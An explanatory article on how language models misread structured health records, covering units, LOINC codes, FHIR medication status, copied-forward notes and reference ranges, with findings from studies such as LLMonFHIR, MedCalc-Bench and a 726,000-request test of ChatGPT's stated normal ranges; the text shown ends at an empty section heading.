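# How language models misread structured clinical records such as labs, units and medication lists

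## What a patient's record contains and how a language model reads it

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a clinic or hospital keeps on a patient. Part of the file is structured data, which is stored in fields with fixed meanings, such as the name of a blood test, its value, its unit and its date. Much of the rest is notes that clinicians write in ordinary prose. In the United States, 69% of nonfederal acute care hospitals reported in 2022 that they let patients fetch such data through apps, according to a government survey cited in *LLMonFHIR* (Schmiedmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2025).

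Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can turn the same file into plain sentences. Clinicians and patients now ask them what a record means, and some consumer chatbots connect to the record directly. Sometimes a model makes a record-based error, which is a false statement about a patient that the model derives from that patient's real record. Medical knowledge only partly prevents these errors, since a model can explain correctly what high potassium does to the heart and still apply the explanation to a result from the wrong year.

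### A small invented record

This section's example is an invented patient, a 67-year-old woman with diabetes who has used two laboratories. Her record contains three blood results, two prescriptions and a note.

| Test | LOINC code | Sample taken | Value | Unit | Reference range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, blood | 2339-0 | 12 March 2025 | 104 | mg/dL | 70–99 |
| Glucose, blood | 15074-8 | 4 September 2026 | 6.9 | mmol/L | 3.9–5.5 |
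| Potassium, serum | 2823-3 | 4 September 2026 | 4.6 | mmol/L | 3.5–5.1 |

| Medicine | Instruction | Prescribed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin 500 mg tablet | One tablet twice daily | 14 May 2024 | Active |
| Lisinopril 10 mg tablet | One tablet daily | 14 May 2024 | Stopped |

*Note, 11 September 2026: Diabetes follow-up. Takes metformin 500 mg twice daily and lisinopril 10 mg daily. Glucose 104 last week. Today: cough has gone since she stopped lisinopril in June. Repeat bloods in three months.*

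LOINC is a code system that gives each kind of laboratory test its own identifier. The unit matters as much as the number. The patient's first laboratory reports glucose in conventional units (mg/dL) and her second in SI units (mmol/L), so her result of 6.9 mmol/L, or about 124 mg/dL, is the higher of the two even though its number is much smaller. The reference range printed beside a result usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people measured by that laboratory's method, and it applies only to results from that method in the same unit.

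A prescription's status also needs careful reading, because it doesn't show what the patient took. Apps fetch records through FHIR, a common standard from the standards body HL7 that delivers a record as separate items. HL7's *MedicationRequest Status Codes* defines "active" as meaning that people can still act on the prescription, and "stopped" as meaning that it ended permanently before the patient had taken every dose. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, the American rulebook for FHIR, notes that a medication list covers what somebody prescribed, which may differ from what the patient consumed. The EHR maker Cerner adds in its documentation for the *medication request* item that the system may not know whether the patient ever filled the prescription.

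The sample data in HL7's guide include an entry for simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, with a 20 mg tablet in the medicine field and "40mg by mouth once daily" in the instruction field. The fields are compatible because two tablets make up the dose, but a reader who mistook the tablet strength for the dose would think it was 20 mg instead of 40 mg.

In the invented note, only the words after "Today" are new. The doctor copied the sentences about her medicines and her glucose from a note written in March 2025, when both were true. Text carried over this way is called copied-forward text, and it is common in hospital notes.

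### From the file to the model's input

The patient can export her record as a document, or an app can send a FHIR request and receive the items one by one. As a FHIR item, the glucose result of March 2025 looks roughly like this, on the pattern of an official example, HL7's *Observation serum bun*:

```
resourceType:       Observation
status:             final
category:           laboratory
code:               2339-0, Glucose (mass/volume) in blood
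effectiveDateTime:  2025-03-12
issued:             2025-03-13
valueQuantity:      104 mg/dL
interpretation:     High
specimen:           Venous blood
referenceRange:     low 70 mg/dL, high 99 mg/dL
```

The blood test has two dates because the laboratory took the sample on one day and released the result on the next. A program that sorts by release date can list a sample taken before a treatment as if it were taken afterward.

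This item is unusually complete. HL7's general definition of a test result, *Resource Observation*, requires only two of the fields above that describe the test, the status and the code. The value, date, specimen and range are optional. HL7's American profile for laboratory results also requires the category "laboratory" and, if one is available, a LOINC code. Under that profile, software must support the value, unit, range and specimen, but a valid result can omit them.

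A programmer who wants a compact display might reduce the item to a table row:

| Date | Test | Result | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-03-12 | Glucose | 104 mg/dL | High |

The row no longer includes the code, the specimen, the release date or the range. It keeps the flag, but without the range a reader can't check it or see that the result is only 5 mg/dL above the limit. The doctor's note shortens the same result to "Glucose 104 last week", which omits the unit and the flag and gives a date that depends on when somebody wrote the sentence. The sentence has been copied unchanged for eighteen months, so "last week" is no longer true.

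Ordinary hospital software causes similar losses before any language model is involved. Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, created the same simulated patient at two American hospitals and exchanged the results of nine tests. The specimen source was missing from one of the two places where the receiving hospital's staff would see the results. Another view, laid out like a spreadsheet, hides units and reference ranges until the clinician hovers over a value.

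Real records are also long. Schmiedmayer and colleagues mention records of over 10,000 items and 800,000 lines, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Models may also overlook information in the middle of a long input. LLMonFHIR, the phone app that the team built at Stanford, therefore gives the model only part of the record. Apple's Health app first collects the items from the patient's hospitals. A filter then keeps only active outpatient medicines and the most recent result or condition of each type. The model, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, receives a list of the remaining items, each labelled with its type, name and date. It responds with a tool call, a request for a program to send the contents of certain items. It writes the reply once those contents have been added to its input.

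That filter would remove the lisinopril prescription from the invented record because the prescription is no longer active. If the note reached the model by some other route, the model would receive the copied sentence about lisinopril without the stopped prescription that contradicts it. The filter should also remove the old glucose result, but if it told tests apart by LOINC code, it would treat the two glucose results as different tests and keep each as the latest of its type.

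Five physicians each asked the app seven questions about each of six synthetic patients and rated the 210 answers. The median accuracy score was 5 out of 5, but scores for the question about recent laboratory values ranged from 0 to 5, largely because the model had trouble fetching the relevant results. About a fifth of the answers that summarised a patient's conditions left some out, in no consistent pattern, and the model tended to describe old conditions as recent. Because the trial used six synthetic patients and a model from 2023, it is better evidence of where errors arise than of how often they occur today.

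### Turning fields into text

Every system that sends records to a model must first turn the selected items into text, a step called serialisation. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) tested how much the format of that text matters. Pator gave five open models the medication histories of 200 synthetic patients in four formats: FHIR code, a table, sentences and a timeline. The task came from medication reconciliation, which means checking listed medicines against what a patient actually takes, but the models only had to name the medicines with the status "active". Pator scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's list that is correct) with recall (the share of the correct medicines that it lists). A perfect score is 1.

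Mistral-7B, a small model, scored 0.72 on FHIR code and 0.91 on sentences. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B did best on FHIR code, with 0.996, but scored only 0.87 on the timeline. But the sentence format listed active medicines under a separate heading, so they were already sorted when the model read them, and the heading may have helped more than the prose. The scoring also required exact names, and most of the large model's false entries on the timeline were correct medicines with a code number still attached.

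A more reliable result is that the models tended to leave out real medicines more than they added false ones. Average recall never exceeded average precision for any model in any format. Strict name matching cannot easily explain this, because a misspelt medicine counts as both an addition and an omission. Mistral-7B's recall fell from 0.96 for patients with one active medicine to 0.24 for those with eleven, while the length of the history made no difference. The models are old and mostly small, so these numbers should not be assumed to hold for current systems.

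Some systems first use another model to summarize the record. In *FHIR-RAG-MEDS* (2025), the small Llama 3.1 8B condenses the FHIR items into a written summary, which is included in the answering model's input. If the small model omits a result, the answering model cannot recover it from the summary.

### Why codes do not settle the meaning

LOINC codes can help prevent confusion between tests because each code specifies six attributes, including the substance, the type of sample and the way of observing it. Code 2339-0 stands for glucose in blood by mass, 15074-8 for glucose in blood by moles, and 2350-7 for glucose in urine. A program that compares codes can tell these tests apart without guessing from the word "glucose".

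But someone has to assign the code, and the necessary information is often scattered or missing. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, write that studies found 6% to 19% of laboratory tests impossible to map accurately to LOINC, but that range comes from a single 2006 study. Abhyankar, Demner-Fushman and McDonald (2012), in *Standardizing clinical laboratory data for secondary use*, could not map 13% of the distinct tests in MIMIC-II, an early version of a public research dataset from one Boston hospital. They failed in nearly 60% of those cases because they could not tell what the test's name meant. The mapped tests still accounted for 94% of all results, so a share of tests can overstate the share of results affected.

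Laboratories also choose different codes for the same test. *Encoding laboratory testing data* (Cholan, Pappas and colleagues, 2022) compared the codes used at five American medical centres with those the test manufacturers recommend, and found that 136 of 331 (41%) differed. One centre accounted for 108 of the 136, so the 41% is a poor guide to American laboratories in general.

Hospitals can use the same code for a test and still record results that are not directly comparable. The two hospitals that Luu and colleagues studied used different instruments but the same LOINC code for D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting. One hospital's entry was 278.721 ng/mL with a reference range below 500, and the other's was 0.368 mcg/mL with a reference range of 0 to 0.50. Both values are averages from tests on a single specimen, but the second converts to 368 ng/mL, about a third higher than the first.

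Troponin I rises when the heart muscle is damaged. The troponin I results were 14 pg/mL at a hospital whose upper limit was 21 and 44.1 pg/mL at one whose upper limit was 45, so both were normal. The 44.1 would suggest a heart attack if it were judged by the first hospital's limit.

Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson examined 6.34 billion results from American cancer patients and found that 92.7% had a unit, but only 73.1% had the expected unit for the code. The gap includes harmless synonyms and units that a program can convert, so it is not a rate of wrong results. Other mismatches require judgement. If a record has g/dL and the expected unit is mg/dL, the recorded unit may be correct, so that the value needs multiplying by 1,000, or somebody may have left out the "m". Their repair program compares both readings with the usual values for that test and picks the more plausible one. *A distributed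 analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* describes a simpler problem at German university hospitals, where the same unit was written in several ways, such as "mg/dL" and "mg / dL", which a program may fail to recognise as the same.

### Seven kinds of error

The invented record is enough to illustrate the main ways in which an answer can go wrong.

| Kind of error | Example |
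|---|---|
| Wrong item fetched | The user asks for her latest glucose, and the model fetches the result of March 2025. |
| Number tied to the wrong test | The model reports 4.6, her potassium, as her glucose. |
| Wrong unit | The model treats 6.9 mmol/L as 6.9 mg/dL and warns of a dangerously low blood sugar. |
| Wrong range | The model judges 104 mg/dL against a limit of 140, meant for samples after a meal, and calls it normal. |
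| Wrong time | The model places the end of lisinopril after the September blood test. |
| Outdated text taken as current | The model includes lisinopril among her present medicines because the copied sentence does. |
| Relevant item left out | The model summarises her diabetes without the September glucose. |

Some of these errors are much easier to spot than others. A glucose of 6.9 mg/dL would alarm anyone who knows the scale, but a mistaken value of 4.6 mmol/L would go unnoticed because it is in the healthy range. The kinds of error also overlap. "Your glucose was 104 last week" repeats outdated text and gets the time wrong, and the patient cannot tell from the sentence alone whether the model used the old laboratory result or the copied line.

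### Errors in the record and errors in the reading

Some patients' records contain false statements before any model reads them. In *LLMD*, Porter, Diehl and colleagues (2024) report contradictory entries for the subtype of the disease in 30% of several thousand people with haemophilia. Such errors can arise when a clinician picks the wrong line in a drop-down menu, or when a medication list mixes what the patient remembers with what a provider entered. Finding the truth may take several documents. For one patient with multiple sclerosis, two later notes gave the date of her last dose of a drug, but only an older note described the side effects that explained why she stopped. The researchers work for PicnicHealth, which collects and organises patients' records and sells a solution to these problems, so their examples may not be typical.

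A checker can find a model error, where the model's answer doesn't match the record, by comparing the two. Finding a record error, where the record doesn't match the patient, requires something else to check against, such as a second source or a conversation with the patient.

The lisinopril example shows the difference between a record error and a model error. If the prescription were still marked "active" and the note contained only the copied sentence, a model that listed the drug would be repeating a record error. In the actual record, the prescription's status and the doctor's new sentence both contradict the copied one, so listing the drug is a model error. If a filter had removed the contradicting items first, the fault would lie in the software around the model, but it would still count as a model error because the full record was enough for a correct answer. When a record contradicts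 itself and nothing in it shows which entry is right, the correct answer reports both.

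## ChatGPT and a blood sugar of 25 with no unit

Hussain and Grundy (2025), in *Advice for Diabetes Self-Management by ChatGPT Models*, compared how three ChatGPT models answered the question "My blood sugar is 25, what should I do?" None of the answers included a question about the unit. GPT-4's answer treated the number as 25 mg/dL, a life-threatening low, and included advice to check again after 15 minutes. The answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini treated it as 25 mmol/L, a severe high, and included advice to get medical attention immediately.

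A millimole of glucose weighs about 180 mg and a litre contains ten decilitres, so 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. A reading of 25 mg/dL is therefore about 1.4 mmol/L, and a reading of 25 mmol/L is about 450 mg/dL. Both are emergencies, but they need opposite treatment. A person at 25 mg/dL needs sugar at once, and the insulin used to bring down a severe high could kill them. Giving sugar to a person at 25 mmol/L would raise their blood sugar further.

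The question comes from a 2023 critique by Sng and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT assumed mg/dL. Hussain and Grundy write that ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 still did so consistently, but in their comparison of three models, only GPT-4 did. The two newer models assumed mmol/L, also without asking. That may have been the better guess, because a person at 25 mg/dL is often too confused to type, although a relative could be typing for them. The comparison gives only one answer per model, so it doesn't show how consistently each model picks a unit.

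Including the unit did not guarantee a correct answer. Another question described sweating and shaking at "around 5 mmol/L", a normal level of about 90 mg/dL. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 both attributed the symptoms to hypoglycaemia unawareness, which means having low blood sugar without feeling it. The user actually had pseudo-hypoglycaemia, which means having symptoms of low blood sugar at a normal level.

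### Which unit errors are visible

Many home meters display values from 20 to 600 mg/dL, or from 1.1 to 33.3 mmol/L where people use SI units. A bare number between 20 and 33 can come from either kind of meter. Outside that range, a model could work out the unit from the number alone, since 6.9 can only be in mmol/L and 104 can only be in mg/dL. Most blood sugar readings fall outside the range, but 25 falls within it, so the model would need to be given the unit.

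Most values read in the wrong unit look ordinary when the conversion factor is much smaller than the ratio of the highest patient result to the lowest. If the factor is larger than that ratio, the two scales don't overlap, and a wrong unit produces a value that no patient has. The highest glucose value on such a meter is 30 times the lowest, and the conversion factor is 18, so the scales overlap a little.

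| Measurement | Conversion | Bare number | One reading | The other reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 1 mmol/L = 18 mg/dL | 25 | 25 mg/dL: dangerously low | 25 mmol/L: dangerously high |
| Creatinine | 1 mg/dL = 88.4 µmol/L | 134 | 134 µmol/L: somewhat raised | 134 mg/dL: impossible |
| Vitamin D | 1 ng/mL = 2.5 nmol/L | 50 | 50 nmol/L: borderline | 50 ng/mL: ample |
| Body weight | 1 kg = 2.2 lb | 154 | 154 lb: average | 154 kg: very heavy, but possible |

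Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, and doctors use it to estimate how well the kidneys work. One common formula, Cockcroft–Gault, estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

```
clearance in mL/min =

   (140 − age) × weight in kg × 0.85 if female
   -------------------------------------------
           72 × creatinine in mg/dL
```

Suppose the 67-year-old woman in the invented record weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 134 µmol/L. Dividing by 88.4 converts this to 1.52 mg/dL, and the formula then gives a clearance of about 40 mL/min. This is a moderate reduction, at which doctors lower the doses of some drugs. If a model enters 134 without converting it, the formula gives 0.45 mL/min. That would mean her kidneys had practically stopped working, which is implausible for someone attending a routine diabetes appointment.

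A unit error in the same formula can also go unnoticed. The patient weighs 70 kg, or 154 pounds, and a model that enters 154 as kilograms gets a clearance of about 88 mL/min. This result is close to normal, so it wouldn't prompt a doctor to recheck it, and the patient might receive a full dose of a drug that her kidneys clear too slowly.

Vitamin D unit errors are just as easy to miss. A level of 50 nmol/L is 20 ng/mL, a common cut-off for deficiency, while 50 ng/mL is 125 nmol/L. A model that confused the units could tell a patient on the edge of deficiency that she has plenty of vitamin D.

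### Grading a calculation step by step

In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle calculations of this kind. They used MedCalc-Bench, a set of patient descriptions with questions that 55 standard medical calculators can answer. The original benchmark accepts any final answer within 5% of the correct one, so some answers pass despite faulty reasoning. In one case, a model had to correct a patient's sodium level for high blood sugar. It used the wrong coefficient and left out a subtraction, but its answer of 135.4 still passed because the correct answer was 137.2.

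Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty cases, which left 940. They used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, to check the formula, the values taken from the description, the arithmetic and the final result. An answer counted as correct only if it passed all four checks. Under this grading, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

A missed conversion usually changes the result by far more than 5%, so the original grading would have rejected most answers with unit errors too. The new method also identifies the cause. It defines a unit error as using a value in a formula without the necessary conversion, or after converting it by the wrong factor or in the wrong direction. The example is the one above, a creatinine of 134 µmol/L used as 134 mg/dL. The judge's instructions also include misread labels, such as mEq/L taken for mmol/L. That mix-up makes no difference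 for potassium, where the two units are equal, but it changes a calcium value by a factor of two.

The team tested eight models and sorted the errors of four by type. One of these was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. When it reasoned step by step without help, it made unit errors in 204 of the 940 cases, or about 22%. Different kinds of help reduced the number by very different amounts:

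| Help given to Llama 3.1 8B | Unit errors |
|---|---|
| None | 204 |
| Running the calculation as code | 181 |
| Looking up the formula | 107 |
| Looking up the formula and running code | 83 |
| One worked example | 82 |
| Criticising and revising its own answer | 46 |

Code made little difference on its own because a program calculates with whatever number the model gives it. If the model enters 134 where the formula needs 1.52, the program returns a wrong answer. Looking up the formula helped much more, probably because a written formula shows which units it needs. The low count for self-revision overstates its benefit, because the number of answers with missing inputs rose from 308 to 716 under that method, and a model can't misconvert a value it never used.

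Llama 3.1 8B is a poor guide to stronger models. Without help, it got 8% of the equation-based questions right, compared with 44% for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models followed the same general trend when given formulas and code, but they did not sort GPT-4o's errors by type.

The unit-error counts are also less certain than the overall scores. The category for wrongly extracted values includes treating µmol/L as mg/dL, so the judge could count the same mistake under two headings. The team compared the judge with medical experts on 46 questions. They agreed 73% to 90% of the time on six types of error, which did not include unit errors.

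The benchmark also had a unit error. Questions about QTc, a measurement of heart rhythm, asked for an answer in seconds, but the answer key was in milliseconds. A model that correctly answered 0.42 would have been compared with 420. The team removed all of these questions.

### Values that no patient could have

Some unit errors produce impossible values, which a reader can notice. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice them too. They took medical exam questions that a model had already answered correctly and changed one number to an impossible value. In one question, a creatinine of 4.2 mg/dL became 420 mg/dL. They also added an answer option stating that the text contained false or impossible information, and told the model to choose it if it applied.

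Under these rules, a model failed if it ignored the impossible number, or if it silently corrected the number and gave the original diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the creatinine question. DeepSeek-V3 failed a question in which the platelet count had risen from 45,000 to 4,500,000 per cubic millimetre.

Penalising a model for a sensible correction it doesn't disclose can be justified, because an impossible value often has more than one possible explanation. A creatinine of 420 mg/dL could be 4.2 mg/dL with a misplaced decimal point, or 420 µmol/L with the wrong label, which is 4.8 mg/dL. Either value means the kidneys are working badly, so a wrong guess would do little harm in this case. In other cases the explanations would lead to different treatment, and a doctor who doesn't know the model guessed has no reason to check.

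Pan and colleagues also ran an open-ended version with 192 health conversations and the six models that had done best on them. In an average of 76% of cases, these models failed a criterion they had previously met after the conversation was changed. This figure covers impossible values and two other kinds of change, irrelevant stories and misleading pressure from the user, so it isn't the failure rate for impossible values alone. The program that made the changes also chose which criterion to target.

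In the exam version, reversing the question (for example, asking which treatment is *not* appropriate) caused the most failures, at 60% on average. The average for impossible values must have been lower, so 60% is a rough upper limit. Two physicians checked 100 of the altered exam questions with impossible values and judged 97% valid, so badly made questions explain few of the failures.

The exam test covered 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Where developers gave version dates, they ranged from August 2024 to June 2025.

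### Newer models on school mathematics

Outside medicine, *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave 13 models the first steps of solutions to school mathematics problems and asked them to finish. In some solutions, the unit changed partway through. One problem asked how many hours a man jogs in two weeks, and the altered solution gave his total as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes. Both totals are correct and lead to four hours if the model keeps track of the unit.

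| Model | Correct with original units | Correct after the unit changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 77% |
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% |

Each model attempted 100 problems in each condition. Of the 13 models, Aravindan and Kejriwal mark only the drops for GPT-4o mini and Ministral 3B as statistically significant, so the apparent weakness of GPT-5.2 may be chance. Some correct answers may also have been marked wrong, such as answers given in seconds, because many of the questions, such as "How long will it take?", do not specify a unit.

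These results suggest that larger recent models rarely mishandle a unit when it is stated. Every altered solution stated its unit, so the results don't show whether the same models would request the missing unit for a blood sugar of 25.

### How units go missing or wrong in records

Hospital data contain both missing and incorrect units. *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records* describes a German project that drew on nearly 800,000 hospital encounters at ten university hospitals. Each LOINC code came with a recommended unit, but hospitals did not have to use it. They could also record the unit in a machine-readable form, a human-readable form, or both, so a program that checked only one could wrongly conclude that a result had no unit.

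The hospitals also differed in their use of capital letters. A program that ignored capitals would correctly treat "ml" and "mL" as the same unit, but it would do the same with "G/L" (billions per litre, used for counting blood cells) and "g/L" (grams per litre). In some results the number did not fit the unit. The researchers often noticed this and told the hospital concerned.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues traced one such mismatch to its cause in *24-hour urinary total protein quantitative detection for pregnant women* (2026). Their laboratory's analyser measured urine protein in mg/dL, and the laboratory's software multiplied each result by 0.01 to convert it to g/L. A sample from a woman who was 38 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure contained more protein than the analyser could measure reliably, so the analyser added a warning letter to the result. The software received "456.56F"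 instead of a plain number and skipped the conversion. A member of staff then deleted the F, which left 456.56 in a field labelled g/L.

The woman had collected 1.2 litres of urine in 24 hours, so the report gave her protein loss as 547.87 g a day, more than all the protein in a person's blood plasma. Her physician questioned the result, which was also out of line with an earlier urine sample that contained only 2.84 g/L. The laboratory repeated the test, got 460.60 and concluded that the two results agreed. Repeating the test could not reveal the error because it was in the conversion. After staff diluted the sample further, the result was 5.30 g/L, or 6.34 g a day. The first reported figure was therefore more than 80 times too high, though the woman's protein loss was still seriously abnormal, far above the limit of 0.15 g a day.

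The first report contained a value, a unit and a reference range, all of which seemed valid. A language model could have detected the error only by identifying the amount as impossible or comparing it with the earlier sample.

### Whether a bare number tests the record

A weakness of the blood sugar question as a test of how models read records is that most records include units. In the American cancer data described earlier, more than nine in ten results had a unit, and some of the rest may have come from tests that don't need one, such as pH. When the unit is missing, it can still be inferred from the reference range. A glucose of 25 beside a range of 3.9 to 5.5 must be in mmol/L. On this view, Hussain and Grundy tested how ChatGPT handles an incomplete message, and their result is limited evidence about an app that fetches complete items from a hospital.

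The objection is largely right about that one question. A model connected to a record could look up the unit, and its failure to ask a user for it doesn't show that it would misread the record. But many people don't connect their records. They type in a number from a meter or a printed report, and they may omit the unit because they have only seen one unit used. Clinicians also omit units in their notes, as in the invented record's "Glucose 104 last week", and a model that receives the note without the laboratory result has no reference range to check.

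The objection also doesn't cover errors made when the unit is present. In the creatinine example from Wang and colleagues, the unit is known and the mistake is failing to convert it. In the case Xiao and colleagues describe, the unit was clearly printed but wrong. The invented patient's two glucose results are both correctly labelled, but a model that compared only the numbers, 104 and 6.9, would report that her blood sugar had fallen by more than 90%, when it had risen by about a fifth.

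## Asking ChatGPT for normal ranges 726,000 times

A lab result is hard to interpret without a reference range, even when the unit is right. Patients who type their results into a chatbot often leave out the printed range, so the model has to supply one from its training. *ChatGPT and reference intervals* (Meyer, Schömig and Streichert, 2025) tested whether three OpenAI models gave consistent reference ranges across 726,000 requests.

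### What "outside the range" means

A laboratory builds a reference range by testing healthy people and setting limits that exclude the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of their results. *Adult Hematology and Clinical Chemistry Laboratory Reference Ranges in a Zimbabwean Population* did this with 769 adults, because Zimbabwean laboratories were using ranges from textbooks and from studies more than ten years old. Only about 19 of the 769 lay beyond each limit, so a few unusual people can shift it.

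This method puts about 5% of healthy people outside the range on any one test. If a healthy person has 20 tests and the results are independent, at least one will probably be outside its range:

```
chance that all 20 results are in range   =  0.95^20   ≈  0.36
chance that at least one is out of range  =  1 − 0.36  =  0.64
```

Real tests are not fully independent. Haemoglobin and haematocrit tend to rise and fall together because both depend on the amount of red blood cells. This makes the true chance somewhat lower than 64%, but a healthy person still gets an average of one out-of-range result per 20 tests. A chatbot that treated every out-of-range result as a sign of disease would alarm many healthy people. Schmiedmayer and colleagues noted that their app sometimes called results excessively high when they were barely outside the range.

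The limits of a reference range also differ from those doctors use to diagnose a disease or guide its treatment. The invented patient's latest glucose, 6.9 mmol/L or about 124 mg/dL, is above her laboratory's range. But she has diabetes, and a common target before meals for adults with diabetes is 80 to 130 mg/dL. If she gave the sample before breakfast, her result was within that target.

### Why the limits differ

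The normal range for creatinine, for example, varies with sex, age and pregnancy. *Adult and paediatric haematology and clinical chemistry laboratory reference limits for Liberia* gives a range of 0.78 to 1.49 mg/dL for men, 0.54 to 1.10 for women and 0.40 to 0.78 for boys aged 6 to 11. A result of 1.2 is therefore normal for a man, high for a woman and very high for a young boy. The ranges differ mainly because people with more muscle produce more creatinine. Pregnancy lowers creatinine because the kidneys filter more blood, so a result that is normal for other women can be a warning sign in a pregnant woman.

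The limits vary even among adults of the same sex. *Determination of reference intervals for common chemistry and immunoassay tests* compares new Kenyan ranges with four others. The upper creatinine limit for men is 92 µmol/L in the Turkish range, 95 in the Indian, 104 in that of the instrument maker Beckman, 109 in the Kenyan and 111 in the Saudi. A man's creatinine of 100 µmol/L is therefore high by the Turkish and Indian ranges and normal by the other three. *Normalization of Reference Ranges for Laboratory Tests Using a Novel Rescaling Approach* attributes such differences to the instruments, their calibration and the people tested.

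### How repeatable the answers were

Meyer and her co-workers took their list of about 120 tests from a German society for laboratory medicine. It included salts, enzymes, blood cell counts, antibodies, drug levels and tumour markers. Each prompt described a 30-year-old man or woman, 170 cm tall and weighing 70 kg, and asked for only a lower limit, an upper limit and a unit. The team sent each prompt to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 100 times per session, in two sessions a day for five days.

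The study measured repeatability with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their mean. The median across tests was 26.5% for the lower limit and 15.8% for the upper limit. If the answers for an upper limit averaged 100, a coefficient of 15.8% would mean a standard deviation of about 16. A result of 105 could then be high according to one answer and normal according to the next.

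The newer models were more consistent. At the upper limit, the median coefficient of variation for GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than twice that for GPT-4 and nearly four times that for GPT-4o. Answers also varied more for tests that laboratories have not standardised, with a coefficient at the lower limit three times that for well-standardised tests. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the models had less good training data about the tests that are not standardised.

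The coefficient of variation can mislead in two ways. When a lower limit is close to zero, a trivial difference between answers produces a huge percentage. For blood pH, a small percentage can hide an important difference. The normal range is about 7.35 to 7.45, so a variation of only 1% would be about 0.07, or most of the width of the range. The low variation that the team reports for pH is therefore weaker evidence of consistent answers than it appears.

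### The 75 tests with inconsistent units

The team excluded any test for which fewer than 80% of the answers used the same unit in the same notation. This removed 75 tests and, together with the other exclusions, left 246,842 of the 726,000 answers for analysis, covering 47 tests. Many of the mismatches were harmless, such as "liter" in one answer and "litre" in another, so the 75 is not a count of tests with dangerous unit errors. Because the main results exclude the tests with the least consistent units, the true variation may be greater.

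Some answers contained serious mistakes. One gave the haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, as 0.36 to 0.45%. These numbers are correct as fractions, but as percentages they are a hundred times too low. Another answer took a target range of 50 to 200 ng/mL for ciclosporin, a drug that prevents the rejection of transplanted organs, and needlessly multiplied both limits by the patient's weight to get 3,500 to 14,000 ng/mL. By that range, a patient with five times the intended maximum in their blood would seem to need more of the drug.

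The team also excluded the 8% of answers that did not follow the requested format, some of which were arguably the best in the study. One model's answer about angiotensin-converting enzyme gave no range because the limits depend on the laboratory's method, and recommended using the range from the laboratory that did the test.

### Repeatable is not the same as correct

Meyer and colleagues did not compare the answers with any laboratory's ranges, so the study cannot show how accurate the answers were. A model that gave the same wrong range every time would have scored perfectly for repeatability.

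Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Lab-AI*, did check accuracy, by asking GPT-4 Turbo 151 questions about 68 tests. Many questions specified the patient's sex or age. Without looking anything up, the model gave a range that matched at least one of several medical references for 58 questions, or 38%. Seven tests accounted for 64 of the questions, and giving every test equal weight raises the figure to 46%. When a program first fetched the relevant entry from MedlinePlus, an American government health website, the model got 150 of 151 right. The answer key came from the same entries, so the second score mainly shows that the model could find and repeat a range in the text it was given.

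### Remembered ranges and printed ranges

Like the blood sugar question without a unit, the 726,000 requests are most relevant to people who type in a result without its reference range. A medical record usually includes the laboratory's own range, so the answers matter for records connected to a model only if the model judges a result by a range from its training instead of the one in the record.

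This error is hard to detect because the two ranges usually classify a result the same way. A creatinine of 300 µmol/L is high by any of the five ranges for men. The error shows only when a result is between the two limits. If a record gives an upper limit of 104 and the model uses a memorized limit of 92, it would wrongly call a result of 100 high.

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could use a range they were given. They asked three models based on Meta's Llama 2 whether real hospital results from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston dataset, were below, within or above the range supplied with each result.

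| Model | Low results classified correctly | High results classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 26.5% | 50.1% |
| OASST | 70.2% | 77.2% |
| WizardLM | 45.8% | 24.1% |

Anyone who can compare two numbers should get all of these right. The test does not show why the models failed. They may have relied on remembered ranges or been bad at comparing numbers or following instructions.

*HealthContradict* (2025) offers a way to separate these explanations, though it tests models on biomedical claims, not laboratory results. It defines over-reliance on remembered knowledge as the share of a model's wrong answers that stay wrong after the model receives the correct information. Measuring this for reference ranges would mean asking about each result twice, with and without the printed range, whereas Hager and colleagues always included the range.

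Newer models usually follow the text they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models did so in at least 94% of cases when the prompt contained a single source and did not call up the model's own knowledge. It is less clear how well this applies when a patient asks "Is my creatinine normal?", because the question may call up knowledge that competes with the range printed on the lab report.

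Some software makes the model use remembered ranges. *A Generative Approach for Semantic Auditing of Electronic Health Records* (2025) describes a program for checking hospital data that asks a model to suggest the normal values for each lab test in a given region. *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction* (2024) asked GPT-4 for the units and ranges of the measurements in two hospital datasets. GPT-4 supplied them for more than 80% of the measurements, but some of its units differed from those in the data. The researchers adjusted the ranges using medical literature. Where the literature had none, they used the middle half of the values in the dataset, which puts about half of those values outside the "normal" range.

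### When the printed range is wrong

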